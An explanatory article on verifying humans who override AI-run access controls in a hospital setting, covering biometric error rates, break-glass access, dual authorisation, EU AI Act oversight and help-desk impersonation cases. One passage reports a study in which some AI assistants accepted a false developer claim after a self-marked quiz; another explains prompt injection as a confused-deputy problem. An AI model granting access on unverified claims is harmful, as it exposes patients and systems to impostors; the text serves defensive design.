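# Human Override of AI-Run Access Controls: Verification, Voice Checks and Audit

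## What an override is and what an AI gatekeeper decides

An access-control system determines whether to allow a request, such as opening a door, displaying a record, resetting a password or running a command. The component that allows or refuses the request is the gatekeeper, and it is an AI gatekeeper if a learned model makes at least part of the decision. An override is a human order that sets aside the gatekeeper's decision in a particular case. Usually an override allows a request that the gatekeeper refused, but it can also do the reverse, as when a manager tells the system to keep out someone it would have admitted.

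A caller might reach the AI gatekeeper that controls a hospital's patient records at night, say she is the medical director, and tell it to open a locked record. A patient may be in danger, and the director may be the only person on hand with the standing to help. Or the caller may be a relative in a custody dispute who found the director's name on the hospital's website. The gatekeeper has difficulty telling which, because it has only a voice on a telephone line and the caller would say much the same thing in either case. The real director has nominal authority, which means her office gives her the right to issue the order whether or not the gatekeeper can verify it.

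### The four questions

Before it acts, the gatekeeper must establish who is calling, whether the caller's office has the authority to give this order, whether the order covers the action the system is about to take, and whether that action is safe.

Authentication deals with who is calling. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies, defines it as a process by which a claimant proves possession and control of "authenticators", such as a password or cryptographic key, bound to an account. It shows only that the caller controls the director's credentials, so a deputy who has borrowed them will also pass. The guidelines do not claim to protect against a user who willingly hands over her credentials.

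Authorisation establishes whether that person may have this action performed. It depends on the powers of the office and on the scope of the order, meaning the actions, objects and period it covers. If the caller really is the medical director, hospital policy may let her open the records of patients under treatment tonight but give her no authority over the record of a neighbour who left the hospital two years ago. Even for a patient under treatment, an order to read the medication list does not cover exporting the whole file.

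A fully authorised action can still do harm. Suppose the hospital locked the record because the patient's violent former partner works on the ward and the file holds her new address. Even if the director is genuine and her order to read the file is within her powers, displaying it on a shared ward screen would be dangerous, and checking her credentials would not reveal that danger. Conversely, a visitor has no right to order the reading of an unconscious patient's allergies, even though reading them carries almost no risk.

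US law makes some of the same distinctions. In the security rule for electronic health information, the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) section *Technical safeguards* requires systems to admit only people or programs that have been granted access rights. It separately requires procedures to verify that a person seeking access is who they claim to be, so a hospital could meet either requirement and fail the other.

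*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) suggests that AI assistants can accept a user's claimed identity without treating it as grounds for new permissions. Abbas and Xu claimed to be the system's developer in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama, and all five rejected the bare claim. Qwen, Mistral and Llama later accepted it based on a quiz that the assistant wrote and marked itself. The conversations included no employee record, signed-in session or cryptographic key, so the quiz could at most test technical knowledge. When asked whether the new status changed what the user could have, Qwen and Mistral both said it brought no new permissions. Llama kept refusing requests for keys and internal addresses.

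The result is only partly reassuring, because Qwen and Mistral were describing their permissions and had no tools to misuse. Abbas and Xu see the danger arising when a developer builds a system that copies the assistant's "verified" into memory or a permission check, so that the assistant's mistake about identity becomes a mistaken grant of access. They argue that identity must come from a component outside the model.

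### False acceptance and false rejection

A password check requires an exact match, but a biometric check measures similarity, because no two captures of the same person's fingerprint, face or voice are identical. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, by Greg Fiumara, explains this with the example of unlocking a phone. At enrolment, the phone turns several samples of the owner's finger or face into a mathematical template. At each later attempt, it makes a new template, compares it with the stored one and computes a similarity score. The phone unlocks if the score is above a set threshold.

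Write *S* for the score and *τ* for the threshold, and let the check accept whenever *S* ≥ *τ*. Two error rates follow:

- False acceptance rate = the probability that *S* ≥ *τ*, given that the person is an impostor.
- False rejection rate = the probability that *S* < *τ*, given that the person is the genuine user.

If *τ* is raised, some impostors who used to pass will fail, and none who used to fail will pass, so false acceptance can only fall or stay the same. The higher threshold also applies to genuine users, so false rejection can only rise or stay the same. This assumes only that the technology is fixed, meaning that the scores themselves do not change. Moving the threshold cannot lower both rates, but a better sensor or algorithm can, by pushing the two groups of scores further apart.

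NIST's *Proprietary Fingerprint Template (PFT) Evaluation III* (2026) measured the trade-off between wrong matches and wrong refusals in one commercial fingerprint matcher. On prints from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, a threshold that wrongly matched 100 in every 10,000 comparisons between different people wrongly refused 23 in every 10,000 comparisons of the same person. Cutting wrong matches to 10 raised wrong refusals to 41, and cutting them to 1 raised wrong refusals to 50. At that strictest setting, the right index finger alone gave 40 wrong refusals and the left alone gave 51, but when NIST combined the scores of both fingers, the figure fell to 13. A designer escapes the trade-off by adding evidence, in this case a second finger.

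These are strictly rates of false *match* and false *non-match*, which count single comparisons. *Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), points out that acceptance and rejection rates also take account of repeated attempts, which can make a large difference. If a check refused a genuine user 5% of the time and allowed three independent tries, all three would fail about once in 8,000 visits, while an impostor's chance of being accepted would roughly triple. Real tries are not independent, since a baker whose work has worn down her fingerprints, for example, may fail every time.

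A false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who get through. The chance that an accepted caller is an impostor also depends on how many impostors call. Quoted rates usually describe impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, measured on people who simply present their own features, but they warn that such a figure gives too little confidence by itself because it leaves out active impersonation.

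Setting the threshold therefore means deciding which mistake is worse. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) says that high-security hardware may have to run at a very low false acceptance rate even when this turns away more genuine users. For telephone checks, *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) warns that a badly chosen threshold can raise the risk of unauthorised access or shut out too many legitimate callers. The hospital cannot simply copy the high-security threshold, because one of the people it turns away may be a doctor with a patient on the operating table.

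### Three kinds of AI gatekeeper

The phrase "AI gatekeeper" covers systems that share little beyond a learned model and the power to refuse access. A *biometric matcher* takes a sample and returns a score. On the hospital's telephone line, it would perform speaker verification, the automated comparison of a voice with a stored sample of the person the speaker claims to be. The score is evidence only of who is calling, so the medical director would score the same whether she wanted a patient's blood type or the hospital's payroll.

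A *conversational assistant* is a language model that talks with the caller and has its own access privileges, so it can open the record itself. Unless its designers add an external identity check, it has to answer all four questions from the conversation alone. It can make both kinds of error, admitting an impostor or refusing the director, but it usually has no score to plot or threshold to adjust. The operator has to estimate the error rates from many test conversations, and the estimates may depend on which conversations are chosen.

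The third kind, a *classifier* that guards another program, may never interact with the caller. The other program, often an AI agent, proposes an action such as fetching a record or deleting a file, and the classifier approves or blocks it. The classifier is suited to checking whether the action is safe and within the scope of what someone asked for. If it uses a score and a threshold, the argument about the two error rates also applies here, with harmful actions in place of impostors. Its only information about the person behind the request comes from the other program. If the agent writes a note saying "requested by the medical director" after an unverified phone call, the classifier is relying on the caller's own claim.

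A hospital might run all three in a row, in which case it matters which one the override sets aside. Overriding a voice mismatch means accepting that the caller is the director despite her score. She can't establish that just by insisting, so other evidence or another person has to confirm it. Overriding a classifier's block means deciding that the action should go ahead despite the apparent danger. That decision requires knowledge of the patient and the system, which proof of identity doesn't provide.

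### The confused deputy

A gatekeeper that can act on its own privileges can also fail in a way that long predates language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers gave a compiler, the program that translates users' code, permission to write in the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the request to the operating system, which allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

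The operating system correctly identified the program and its permissions, but it never checked whose authority lay behind this particular write. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and Hardy attributes the failure to its inability to keep the two apart. A confused deputy is a program in this position, which has more privileges than its user and is induced to use them on the user's behalf.

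Hardy's colleagues first tried a command that let the compiler declare which authority it was using. This would have prevented the accident, but some of their programs needed more than two authorities, and the scheme did not extend easily to privileges other than file access. Hardy came to favour "capabilities", references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

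The hospital's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It can open every record because it serves every clinician, but the caller can't open any until someone verifies her. If the assistant fetches the file because she asked, the record system receives a permitted request from an authorised program.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models make the confused deputy problem worse. A model draws no inherent line between its developer's instructions and the other text it reads. He thinks a designer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit what it can do once confused. This supports using a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against fixed rules before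 it runs. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. Under that rule, the assistant would have no power over records while it listened to an unverified caller, and a verified override would restore that power.

### Two demands on an override

The right person must be able to use an override in time, and any use by someone else must be noticed.

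These two demands resemble the two error rates but cover more. A voice check that never rejected the director would still be no help to her if the telephone system were down or the only person able to confirm her order were asleep. The other demand includes the word "unnoticed" because no probabilistic check keeps out every impostor. One will eventually get through, and the hospital then depends on somebody finding out. The US rule in eCFR requires both a procedure for obtaining necessary health information during an emergency and mechanisms that record and examine activity in the systems that hold it. The familiar way to combine them is break-glass access, which lets a user in without normal permission in an emergency, on condition that the system records the access and someone reviews it.

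The demands also conflict. NPSA says that biometric doors typically have false non-match rates of 1–5% and that some people will never be able to use the sensor, so every such system needs an exception route. It warns that attackers will target that route if it is weaker than the biometric check. It therefore advises making the exception at least as secure as the main check and accepting that it may be slower. That trade-off is sensible at an office door, but an override meant for emergencies can tolerate much less delay.

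## Deciding what may be overridden, and by whom

Before the medical director calls, the hospital has to decide which refusals a person may override, who may do so and how long the exception lasts. Medicine usually handles this with break-glass access, named after the pane in front of a fire extinguisher. Anyone can break the pane, but they have to do it deliberately, and everyone can see afterwards that it was broken.

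### Break-glass access step by step

Suppose a doctor on the night shift asks for a record that she has no ordinary permission to read. Her request goes through six steps:

1. The system checks her login, finds that she has no permission for this record and refuses.
2. A warning tells her that she may go on in an emergency but will have to answer for it later.
3. She gives a reason, either from a list or in her own words.
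4. The system grants access for this occasion only.
5. It notifies someone responsible for her work, such as the head of her department.
6. That person reviews the access and, if the reason looks weak, asks for an explanation or starts disciplinary proceedings.

The break-glass system accepts any reason the doctor gives, without testing whether the emergency is real. The doctor knows that a superior will read the reason, and this discourages misuse. Such access therefore depends on authentication. If the hospital doesn't know who is on the telephone, it will have nobody to question afterwards, so an unverified caller should not have break-glass access.

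Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues (2010), in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare*, describe a system of this kind at Hospital S. João in Porto, the second-largest hospital in Portugal. A Portuguese law of 2005 restricted access to genetic information, and the hospital authorized 11 doctors to read genetic reports. Other doctors might still need a report in an emergency, so the hospital gave them a break-glass route. The software marks genetic reports as it collects them. If a doctor outside the group asks for a marked report, the warning appears, and the system records the time, the report, her choice and any reason she gives. It keeps this record even if she decides not to open the report, and it emails a weekly summary to her superior.

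In the first 15 weeks, doctors outside the group made 385 attempts and went ahead with 208 of them. Farinha and colleagues conclude that the warning stops access that nothing else would have prevented. That is plausible, but they also note that some users may have mistaken the unfamiliar screen for a software error and tried several times, which would inflate the number of attempts. They had not yet studied how superiors handled the justifications, so we can't tell from the figures how many of the 208 were emergencies. One of the most common reasons doctors gave was that they thought they should belong to the authorised group. If they were right, the hospital needed to add them to it, or they would have to declare an emergency to do their ordinary work.

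The hospital took four years and four months to get from the published law to a working system. It spent two years and five months turning the law into its own rules, and another year and a month on the technical specification. The programming was quicker because the hospital could adapt its existing record system.

### Approval in advance and reserve accounts

Under break-glass access, a second person judges the override after it happens. A hospital can instead require that person's approval beforehand. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, calls this dual authorisation. The system carries out selected actions only if two authorised people approve them, so a dishonest employee can't act alone and an impostor has to deceive two people. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also advises organisations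 to consider the risk of requiring dual authorisation where public safety depends on an immediate response.

Neither arrangement helps if the software that checks logins has failed, so a hospital may keep a reserve account that works without the usual systems. NIST calls such accounts "accounts of last resort" and separates them from emergency accounts, which an organisation creates during a crisis, perhaps skipping its normal approval process. Emergency accounts should expire automatically after a set period, but an account of last resort has to stay available in case the usual systems fail.

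A permanent account with wide powers is also a target for theft when there is no emergency. If several people share it, the log may not show which of them used it, and the hospital has to change the password whenever one of them leaves. NIST lists shared and emergency accounts among the types that an organisation may wish to prohibit because of the added risk.

The choice depends largely on whether a later review could repair a mistake. A doctor who reads a medication list without good reason invades the patient's privacy, but the damage is limited and the prospect of review discourages this. Delaying a doctor who needs the list could lead to a patient's death, so break-glass access suits this case. Approval in advance is better for exporting files, because review can't recall a file that has left the hospital and few emergencies require an export within minutes. The reserve account should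 be for times when the gatekeeper has failed. If staff can use it to get past a working gatekeeper, it becomes the weak exception route that NPSA warns about.

### Writing a partial override into the rules

Simple forms of break-glass access open everything once someone declares an emergency. In *Controlled BTG*, Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman (2020) propose a way to open only part of a system. They start from attribute-based access control, which grants or denies each request using rules about the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances. In their sample policy, a nurse or physician may set a medical device's flow rate if the patient is assigned to their care.

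One component evaluates the rules and another carries out the decision. If the decision is "deny", the clinician may declare an emergency, and the system then generates a second request. The first component checks that request against a break-glass policy, so the override can also be denied.

Take a physician, and let *P* be the set of resources she may normally use. Let *R* be the restricted set, which no emergency opens. For any resource *x* that the hospital has listed:

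- In normal operation, the system permits access if and only if *x* ∈ *P*.
- During an emergency, it permits access if and only if *x* ∉ *R*.

In an emergency, the physician can therefore use a resource normally reserved for nurses, as long as it is outside *R*. If a resource is in both *P* and *R*, she can use it on an ordinary day but loses access during an emergency. Tasali and colleagues include in *R* the access rules themselves, certain patient information such as VIP status, and other critical resources that the hospital chooses. An administrator may edit the access rules on an ordinary day but not during an emergency, so nobody can use a brief emergency to give herself a permanent permission.

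The override is also limited to one patient, but it covers both his record and the devices attached to him, so the doctor doesn't have to break the glass again for each item. It lasts until a clinician declares the emergency over. Tasali and colleagues avoid a default time limit because busy staff may forget it and lose access in the middle of treatment. But staff can just as easily forget to close an emergency, which leaves the record open. A hospital could address both risks by setting a time limit, warning the clinician before it runs out, and letting them extend it.

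An emergency grant comes with conditions, such as more detailed logging. If the system can't meet them, it grants access anyway and enters an "uncontrolled" state, which it can leave only after an audit. This rule is sensible for a device that keeps a patient alive but would be a poor one for exporting files.

Tasali and colleagues also studied the override rules of one of the largest US health care groups, which are partial in a different way. Emergency and mental health clinicians there can break the glass for patients of a federally funded substance abuse clinic. Primary care doctors can't, but they can break the glass for mental health patients and those marked confidential. Clinicians don't need to break the glass for a patient they have seen in the past 30 days or will see in the next 30.

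Rules this detailed can interact in unexpected ways. Tasali and colleagues ran their sample policy through a testing tool and found that their first version was wrong. They had combined the rules so that any "deny" prevailed, which they considered the safest choice. After they added default refusals to cover some gaps, the system denied a nurse's emergency request to set the flow rate. The rule about flow rates permitted the request, but a separate rule about starting an emergency returned "deny". They fixed the fault by letting any "permit" prevail, though this means a single careless permission is enough to let a request through.

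The sample policy restricts what may be overridden much more tightly than who may override it. Any user can start an emergency, and the tests confirm that a visitor, such as a doctor from another hospital with temporary credentials, can then change the flow rate. In Porto, by contrast, each user's profile specifies whether she may break the glass. Tasali and colleagues did not build their system or test its performance, so there is no evidence yet of how it would work at a bedside.

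### What the rules require

Entry AC-3(10) in NIST's catalogue calls for an audited override of automated access controls, under conditions and by roles that the organisation defines. NIST gives two examples of when an organisation might need one, a threat to human life and an event that threatens its ability to carry out critical work, and adds that people should use the override only in the circumstances the organisation has defined. The hospital is left with the difficult task of choosing the conditions and roles. If it chose "any urgent need" as the condition and "all staff" as the role, it would complete the entry but restrict almost nobody.

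The US security rule for health information, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), prescribes less about how an override should work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists the emergency access procedure as "Required", so a hospital must have one. Other safeguards, such as automatic logoff, are "Addressable", which means that a hospital may document why one is unreasonable in its setting and adopt an equivalent measure if that is reasonable.

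The HIPAA clause doesn't specify who may obtain information in an emergency or mention break-glass software. A reserve account might be enough, but the rule also requires a unique name or number for tracking each user, which is a reason not to share the account. The rule's section on contingency planning covers emergencies such as fire, vandalism, system failure and natural disaster. A break-glass button inside the record system won't work if a fire has destroyed that system, so a hospital that relies only on the button hasn't planned for all of these emergencies.

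The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its rules on human oversight, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines by list. Developers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system in a safe state. It isn't obvious which state is safe for a gatekeeper, because a drug store should probably stay locked while a fire exit should open.

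Article 14 gives overseers the power to override a high-risk AI system's output. Being refused access doesn't give someone that power, and overriding the output doesn't give anyone a right to what the system protects. If a high-risk access system misidentified the medical director, an overseer could set that finding aside, but the director would still need authorisation to open the record.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification. Before an organisation acts on such an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law may lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule doesn't require a second person to agree before a match is disregarded, which makes sense if the main danger is that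 the system will pick out the wrong person.

The two-person rule would not apply to the hospital's voice check. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes remote identification as comparing people with a reference database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, contains the same exclusion. The exclusion would not cover a camera that searched everyone in the lobby for faces on a watchlist. The rest of Article 14 would apply to the hospital's gatekeeper only if it counted as high-risk on some other ground.

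These duties don't bind anyone yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The list includes remote biometric identification. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety legislation already regulates.

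### Rules that no one may override

Tasali and colleagues' restricted set binds everyone during an emergency, and the coding agent Claude Code has similar hard denies. Should a hospital have rules like these?

The argument for rules that nobody can override starts with the fact that a dangerous request can pass every identity check. An impostor who has the director's credentials also has her powers, and a director acting under threat will pass authentication because she is genuine. An absolute rule works in both cases because it doesn't depend on who is asking. It may even protect the director, since there is little point in threatening her to do something the system won't allow. Requiring a second person's approval offers some of the same protection, but fails if the attacker can deceive or threaten both people.

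The rule also blocks legitimate officials in cases that its designers did not foresee. The health group that bars primary care doctors from breaking the glass on records from a substance abuse clinic could face such a case. Suppose a patient collapses in a primary care office during a snowstorm, and the doctor needs to know what the clinic prescribed before she can safely give him anything. The rule would deny her access even though both she and the emergency are genuine. Whoever wrote it may have assumed that an emergency department would treat any such patient.

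Tasali and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody should need the restricted resources in an emergency, because staff can override every other permission and so have no reason to edit the access rules. This is a good argument as long as the other rules work as intended, but the rules in their first version would have refused a nurse during an emergency, and no administrator could have corrected them until someone ended the emergency. The argument is also weaker for patient information than for access rules, because the doctor may need a fact about the patient.

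The disagreement is about how sure the designers can be that no real emergency will require an action before someone can get it done through ordinary channels. They can be fairly sure of this for switching off the audit trail, but not for reading a patient's clinical record, so an absolute rule there would be a mistake. Partial overrides reduce the number of hard cases. For the patient whose former partner works on the ward, the hospital can lock her new address and let the treating doctor see the rest of her record.

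A rule that no one can override during an emergency can still be changed afterwards. In Tasali and colleagues' design, an administrator can change the access rules once the emergency is over, and a hospital could require a second administrator to agree. An impostor would then have to wait and convince another person. An official with an unforeseen case could get access the same way, but it might come too late for her patient, and a hospital that adopts the rule has to accept that risk.

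The hospital in the running example could divide the powers as follows. Each row assumes that the hospital has already verified the person giving the order. The time limits are matters of judgement.

| Action | Who may override | Second person beforehand? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the medication and allergy list of a patient under treatment | Any clinician on duty | No | When a clinician ends the emergency, or at the end of the shift unless extended |
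| Read the rest of that patient's clinical record | Treating doctor or medical director | No | Same |
| Display a locked home address | Medical director | Yes | After one viewing |
| Export a patient's whole file | Medical director | Yes | After one export |
| Stop the AI gatekeeper | Duty manager | No to stop it, yes to restart it | On restart |
| Change the access rules or switch off the audit trail | No one during an emergency | Not applicable | Not applicable |

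## Verifying the person who gives the order

Under the hospital's division of powers, the medical director may order the export of a patient's file if a second person agrees. When a caller says she is the director, the gatekeeper has to match her to a person on the staff register, and then match that person's order to the exact action the system will run. The sequence of the checks matters because most of them rely on an earlier one.

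### From the claim to the grant

The gatekeeper first takes the person's name, office and requested action, but grants nothing yet. This step doesn't stop impostors, but it establishes what the gatekeeper has to verify in later steps. The gatekeeper should also reveal no information at this stage, since an impostor who learns, for example, that the director is on leave will be better prepared for the next call.

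The system then looks up the director in the staff register, which shows whether she still works at the hospital and holds the office, and which telephone number and keys belong to her. The lookup stops a caller who has invented a name or who left the job last month. It also lets the hospital use its own number for the director instead of one that the caller supplies. It doesn't stop someone who has found the real director's name, and it depends on the register being accurate. If an administrator changed her number an hour ago at an impostor's request, every later check that uses the number will reach the impostor.

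The gatekeeper now requires evidence that the caller can't have copied. A relative in a custody dispute who poses as the director may know her staff number and date of birth, and may even have a recording of her voice. He can't copy a cryptographic key that never leaves a device she carries. Requiring the key stops an impostor who only has information about her, though he could still steal the device.

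The gatekeeper next makes an out-of-band check by contacting the director through a different channel from the one the request arrived on, for example by calling her registered number. This stops an impostor who controls only the first channel, such as someone who has taken over her email account or faked the caller ID shown to the hospital. It fails if the impostor has her phone, or if she says yes without listening.

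The gatekeeper reads the exact action back to the director: export the whole file of this patient, to this recipient, once, within the next ten minutes. This makes sure she knows what she is agreeing to, catches misunderstandings, and prevents someone from using a genuine approval for a different action. The wording has to come from the command the system will run. If it comes from the caller's description, the director may confirm one thing while the system does another. Even a careful read-back doesn't establish whether the export is a good idea.

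The gatekeeper applies the hospital's rules on who may override what only after this verification. If the rules allow the export, it should grant that one export and not a general session in which the caller can ask for more. It should also notify the director at addresses that were on the register before the call, so that she has a chance to object if an impostor has passed every check.

A caller who fails a verification step shouldn't be able to choose an easier one. It is better to fall back on another authorised person whom the hospital can verify. A doctor with a patient on the operating table needs the record, but it rarely matters whose login opens it.

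### Choosing the evidence

Knowledge questions are the weakest evidence because other people usually know the answers too. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of its identity guidelines, forbids services from prompting users for security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose passwords. A staff number or a manager's name can help the gatekeeper find the right entry in the register, but it is weak evidence of who is speaking.

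A one-time code shows that someone can see a particular phone or code generator at that moment. But the director can still read the code, before it expires, to an impostor on the phone who poses as the hospital's IT staff. For this reason NIST does not count texted codes, code generators or printed lists of codes as "phishing-resistant". It places extra restrictions on codes sent over the public telephone network and advises services to check first for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card or the transfer of the number to another carrier. It does not allow email for out-of-band authentication.

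Calling the registered number also depends on the telephone network, but it lets the gatekeeper read back the action. The call must also concern the right request. NIST no longer accepts a method in which the user compares a code on two screens and presses "approve", because users press it without comparing, sometimes just to stop a stream of unwanted prompts. The user must instead transfer the code from one channel to the other. On the hospital's line, the gatekeeper could read six digits to the caller, and the director would then type them into an app on her registered phone, which ties her approval to that call. If she only had to answer "yes" on her phone, she might approve an impostor's call, thinking it was her own.

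A hardware key avoids the problem of codes that people read aloud. The hospital's system sends the key a fresh random challenge, the director enters a PIN and touches the key, and the key signs the challenge. The signature also covers the address of the site that requested it, so a signature made on a fake login page doesn't work on the real one. No one can dictate such a signature over the telephone, so the director has to move her order to a signed-in screen. This is inconvenient, but the screen can show her exactly what she is about to authorise.

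Temoshok and colleagues arrange the evidence into three authentication assurance levels:

- Level 1 gives "basic confidence" and requires only one factor, such as a password.
- Level 2 requires two different factors, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The service must also offer a phishing-resistant option, and US federal agencies must require their staff to use one.
- Level 3 requires a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device, together with a second factor such as a PIN. This excludes keys that a phone copies to its owner's other devices.

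A fingerprint or other biometric match doesn't count as an authenticator by itself at any level. It has to accompany a physical device.

These levels apply to logins over a network, and Temoshok and colleagues do not address admission to buildings. A hospital can apply the same reasoning to the door of its drug store, but it can't claim that the door meets a level. The levels also describe only the moment of login. At level 3, the recommended limits are 12 hours for a whole session and 15 minutes without activity, so a colleague could sit down at the director's screen ten minutes after she walked away and find her still logged in. An override that exposes a home address or exports a file should therefore require her to use the key again.

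A second approver adds another person's judgement to the evidence about identity, provided that the hospital verifies the approver just as carefully. An in-person check relies on a badge, a photograph or a colleague who knows the director. It is slow and depends on the attention of whoever is at the desk, but a distant impostor can't pass it at all. The hospital also has to consider how each method can fail the real director:

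| Evidence | What lets an impostor pass | What stops the real director |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Facts from a website, a colleague or a stolen file | A forgotten answer |
| One-time code | Her phone or code generator, or her reading the code to him | No signal, or a new phone |
| Call-back to a registered number | Control of that number, or a false entry in the register | A missed call |
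| Hardware key | The key and its PIN | A key left at home |
| Second approver | A deceived approver, or control of the approver's account | Nobody available at night |
| In-person check | A convincing badge and an inattentive guard | Distance |

### Combining two checks

Several checks can be much stronger than one, but only if an impostor who passes the first is still likely to fail the second. Suppose that 5% of impostors pass each of two checks. The probability that an impostor passes both is

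P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given that he passed the first).

Suppose each of two checks passes 5% of impostors. If the checks are independent, an impostor who passes the first is no more likely than any other to pass the second, so 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of impostors, or one in 400, pass both. Now suppose the first check is a code sent to the director's phone, the second is a call to the same phone, and whoever holds the phone passes both. Every impostor who passes the first check then passes the second, so 5% of impostors, or one in 20, get through, the same as with a single check. Most real pairs of checks fall between these two cases. For example, if 40% of the impostors who pass the first check also pass the second, 2% of all impostors pass both.

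The share of genuine callers rejected depends on whether the two checks fail them on the same occasions. If each check wrongly rejects 3% of them independently, a genuine caller passes both with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, so requiring both rejects 5.9%. These failures can be independent even when the two checks share a phone, because the director may mistype the code on one occasion and miss the call on another. The hospital would then turn away almost twice as many genuine callers as it would with one check and let in as many impostors.

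The number of factors is a poor guide to the strength of a check. A designer has to ask what single theft, deception or administrative change would defeat all of them. A hardware key and a call to the ward's landline are a better pair than two messages to the director's mobile, because someone who steals that phone can read both messages but still lacks the key and can't answer the landline.

### A help-desk reset is an override

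When a caller can't log in because she has lost her password or phone, a help-desk agent can reset the account and let her choose new credentials. This override is powerful because the login system will accept those credentials from then on.

The help desk can also become the weak exception route that NPSA warns about. Suppose the normal login admits 0.25% of impostors and the help desk resets the account for 5% of them. If an impostor can try both and the outcomes are independent, the chance of success is 1 − (0.9975 × 0.95), or about 5.2%, which removes almost all the benefit of the stronger login.

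Temoshok and colleagues set separate rules for account recovery. They recognise four general methods: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to a registered address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the identity check from enrolment. They do not list security questions. A service may also let an agent handle the recovery if it bases that method on a documented risk analysis. Codes sent by text message or voice call expire after at most 10 minutes, and those sent by email after at most 24 hours.

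To recover a level 2 account, the user must supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, supply one code and a working authenticator, or repeat the identity check. The rule for level 3 depends on how the organisation first checked the person's identity. If it used the highest standard, which includes an attended session on site, recovery requires a biometric comparison with the sample from that session. Otherwise, the level 2 rules apply. A director who logs in with a hardware key might therefore recover her account with a printed code and a texted one, neither of which resists phishing. A hospital that buys hardware keys needs to check how it enrolled their owners, or account recovery will be less secure than login.

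The service must also notify the account's owner of every recovery. It must support at least two notification addresses, and for recovery at level 3 it must also send a letter. Changing the telephone number that receives codes counts as adding a new authenticator, so an agent can't treat it as a routine contact update.

Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, has sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, alleging that the desk did almost none of this in August 2023. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox had told the agents since January 2023 to use a verification and self-reset tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, they were to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox alleges that an intruder posing as an employee obtained new passwords for two systems without answering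 any such question. It says the agents then reset the employee's second login factor twice, changed the phone number that received login codes, and failed to send the emails that should have alerted the employee and the manager. The intruder allegedly did the same with an IT security employee's account, which gave access to more privileged parts of the network.

If these allegations are true, the account's two factors offered no more protection than one, since the same help desk could reset both. Clorox's fallback questions would not have helped much either, because a manager's name is easy to find. The missing notifications may have mattered more, since a message to the real employee could have revealed the first reset before the intruder moved to the second account.

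Cognizant denies responsibility. In a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2025), it says that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, told the same outlet that a fair assessment would require the full call transcripts. The lawsuit includes only portions of them. Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, about $50 million for repairs and the rest because it could not ship products.

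No court has decided whose account is right. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reports that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit proceed. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton, adds that the court treated password and login-factor resets as critical security functions rather than low-level administrative work, and that neglecting them could support a claim of gross negligence.

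Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks and Spencer, described better-prepared attackers to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said they first got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation", appearing as a particular individual, "with their details", rather than simply asking for a new password. He added that the point of entry partly involved a third party. The company noticed the attackers two days later and estimated its lost profit at £300 million before insurance. Norman did not say whether they had deceived a help desk, or which details they had. If the details were personal facts, they are the kind of evidence that an impostor can copy.

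Even less is certain about the September 2023 intrusion at MGM Resorts, the US casino company. Scripps News' *Five defendants charged in connection with 2023 MGM, Caesars cyberattacks* reports that the attackers impersonated an employee and called the IT help desk. BTW Media's *MGM Resorts when a digital identity failure reached the hotel floor* finds no confirmation of this in MGM's public filings, where the company acknowledged unauthorised access and an effect on earnings of about $100 million but did not describe how the attackers entered. The article traces the popular story of a ten-minute call to claims from the criminals' side. The story is plausible, but if there was such a call, nobody outside the investigation knows what evidence the agent asked for. By contrast, Caesars Entertainment, which suffered an intrusion in the same period, said that the attackers had deceived an outsourced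 IT vendor, according to The Nevada Globe's *Las Vegas Authorities Charge Juvenile in 2023 MGM & Caesars Hacks* (2025).

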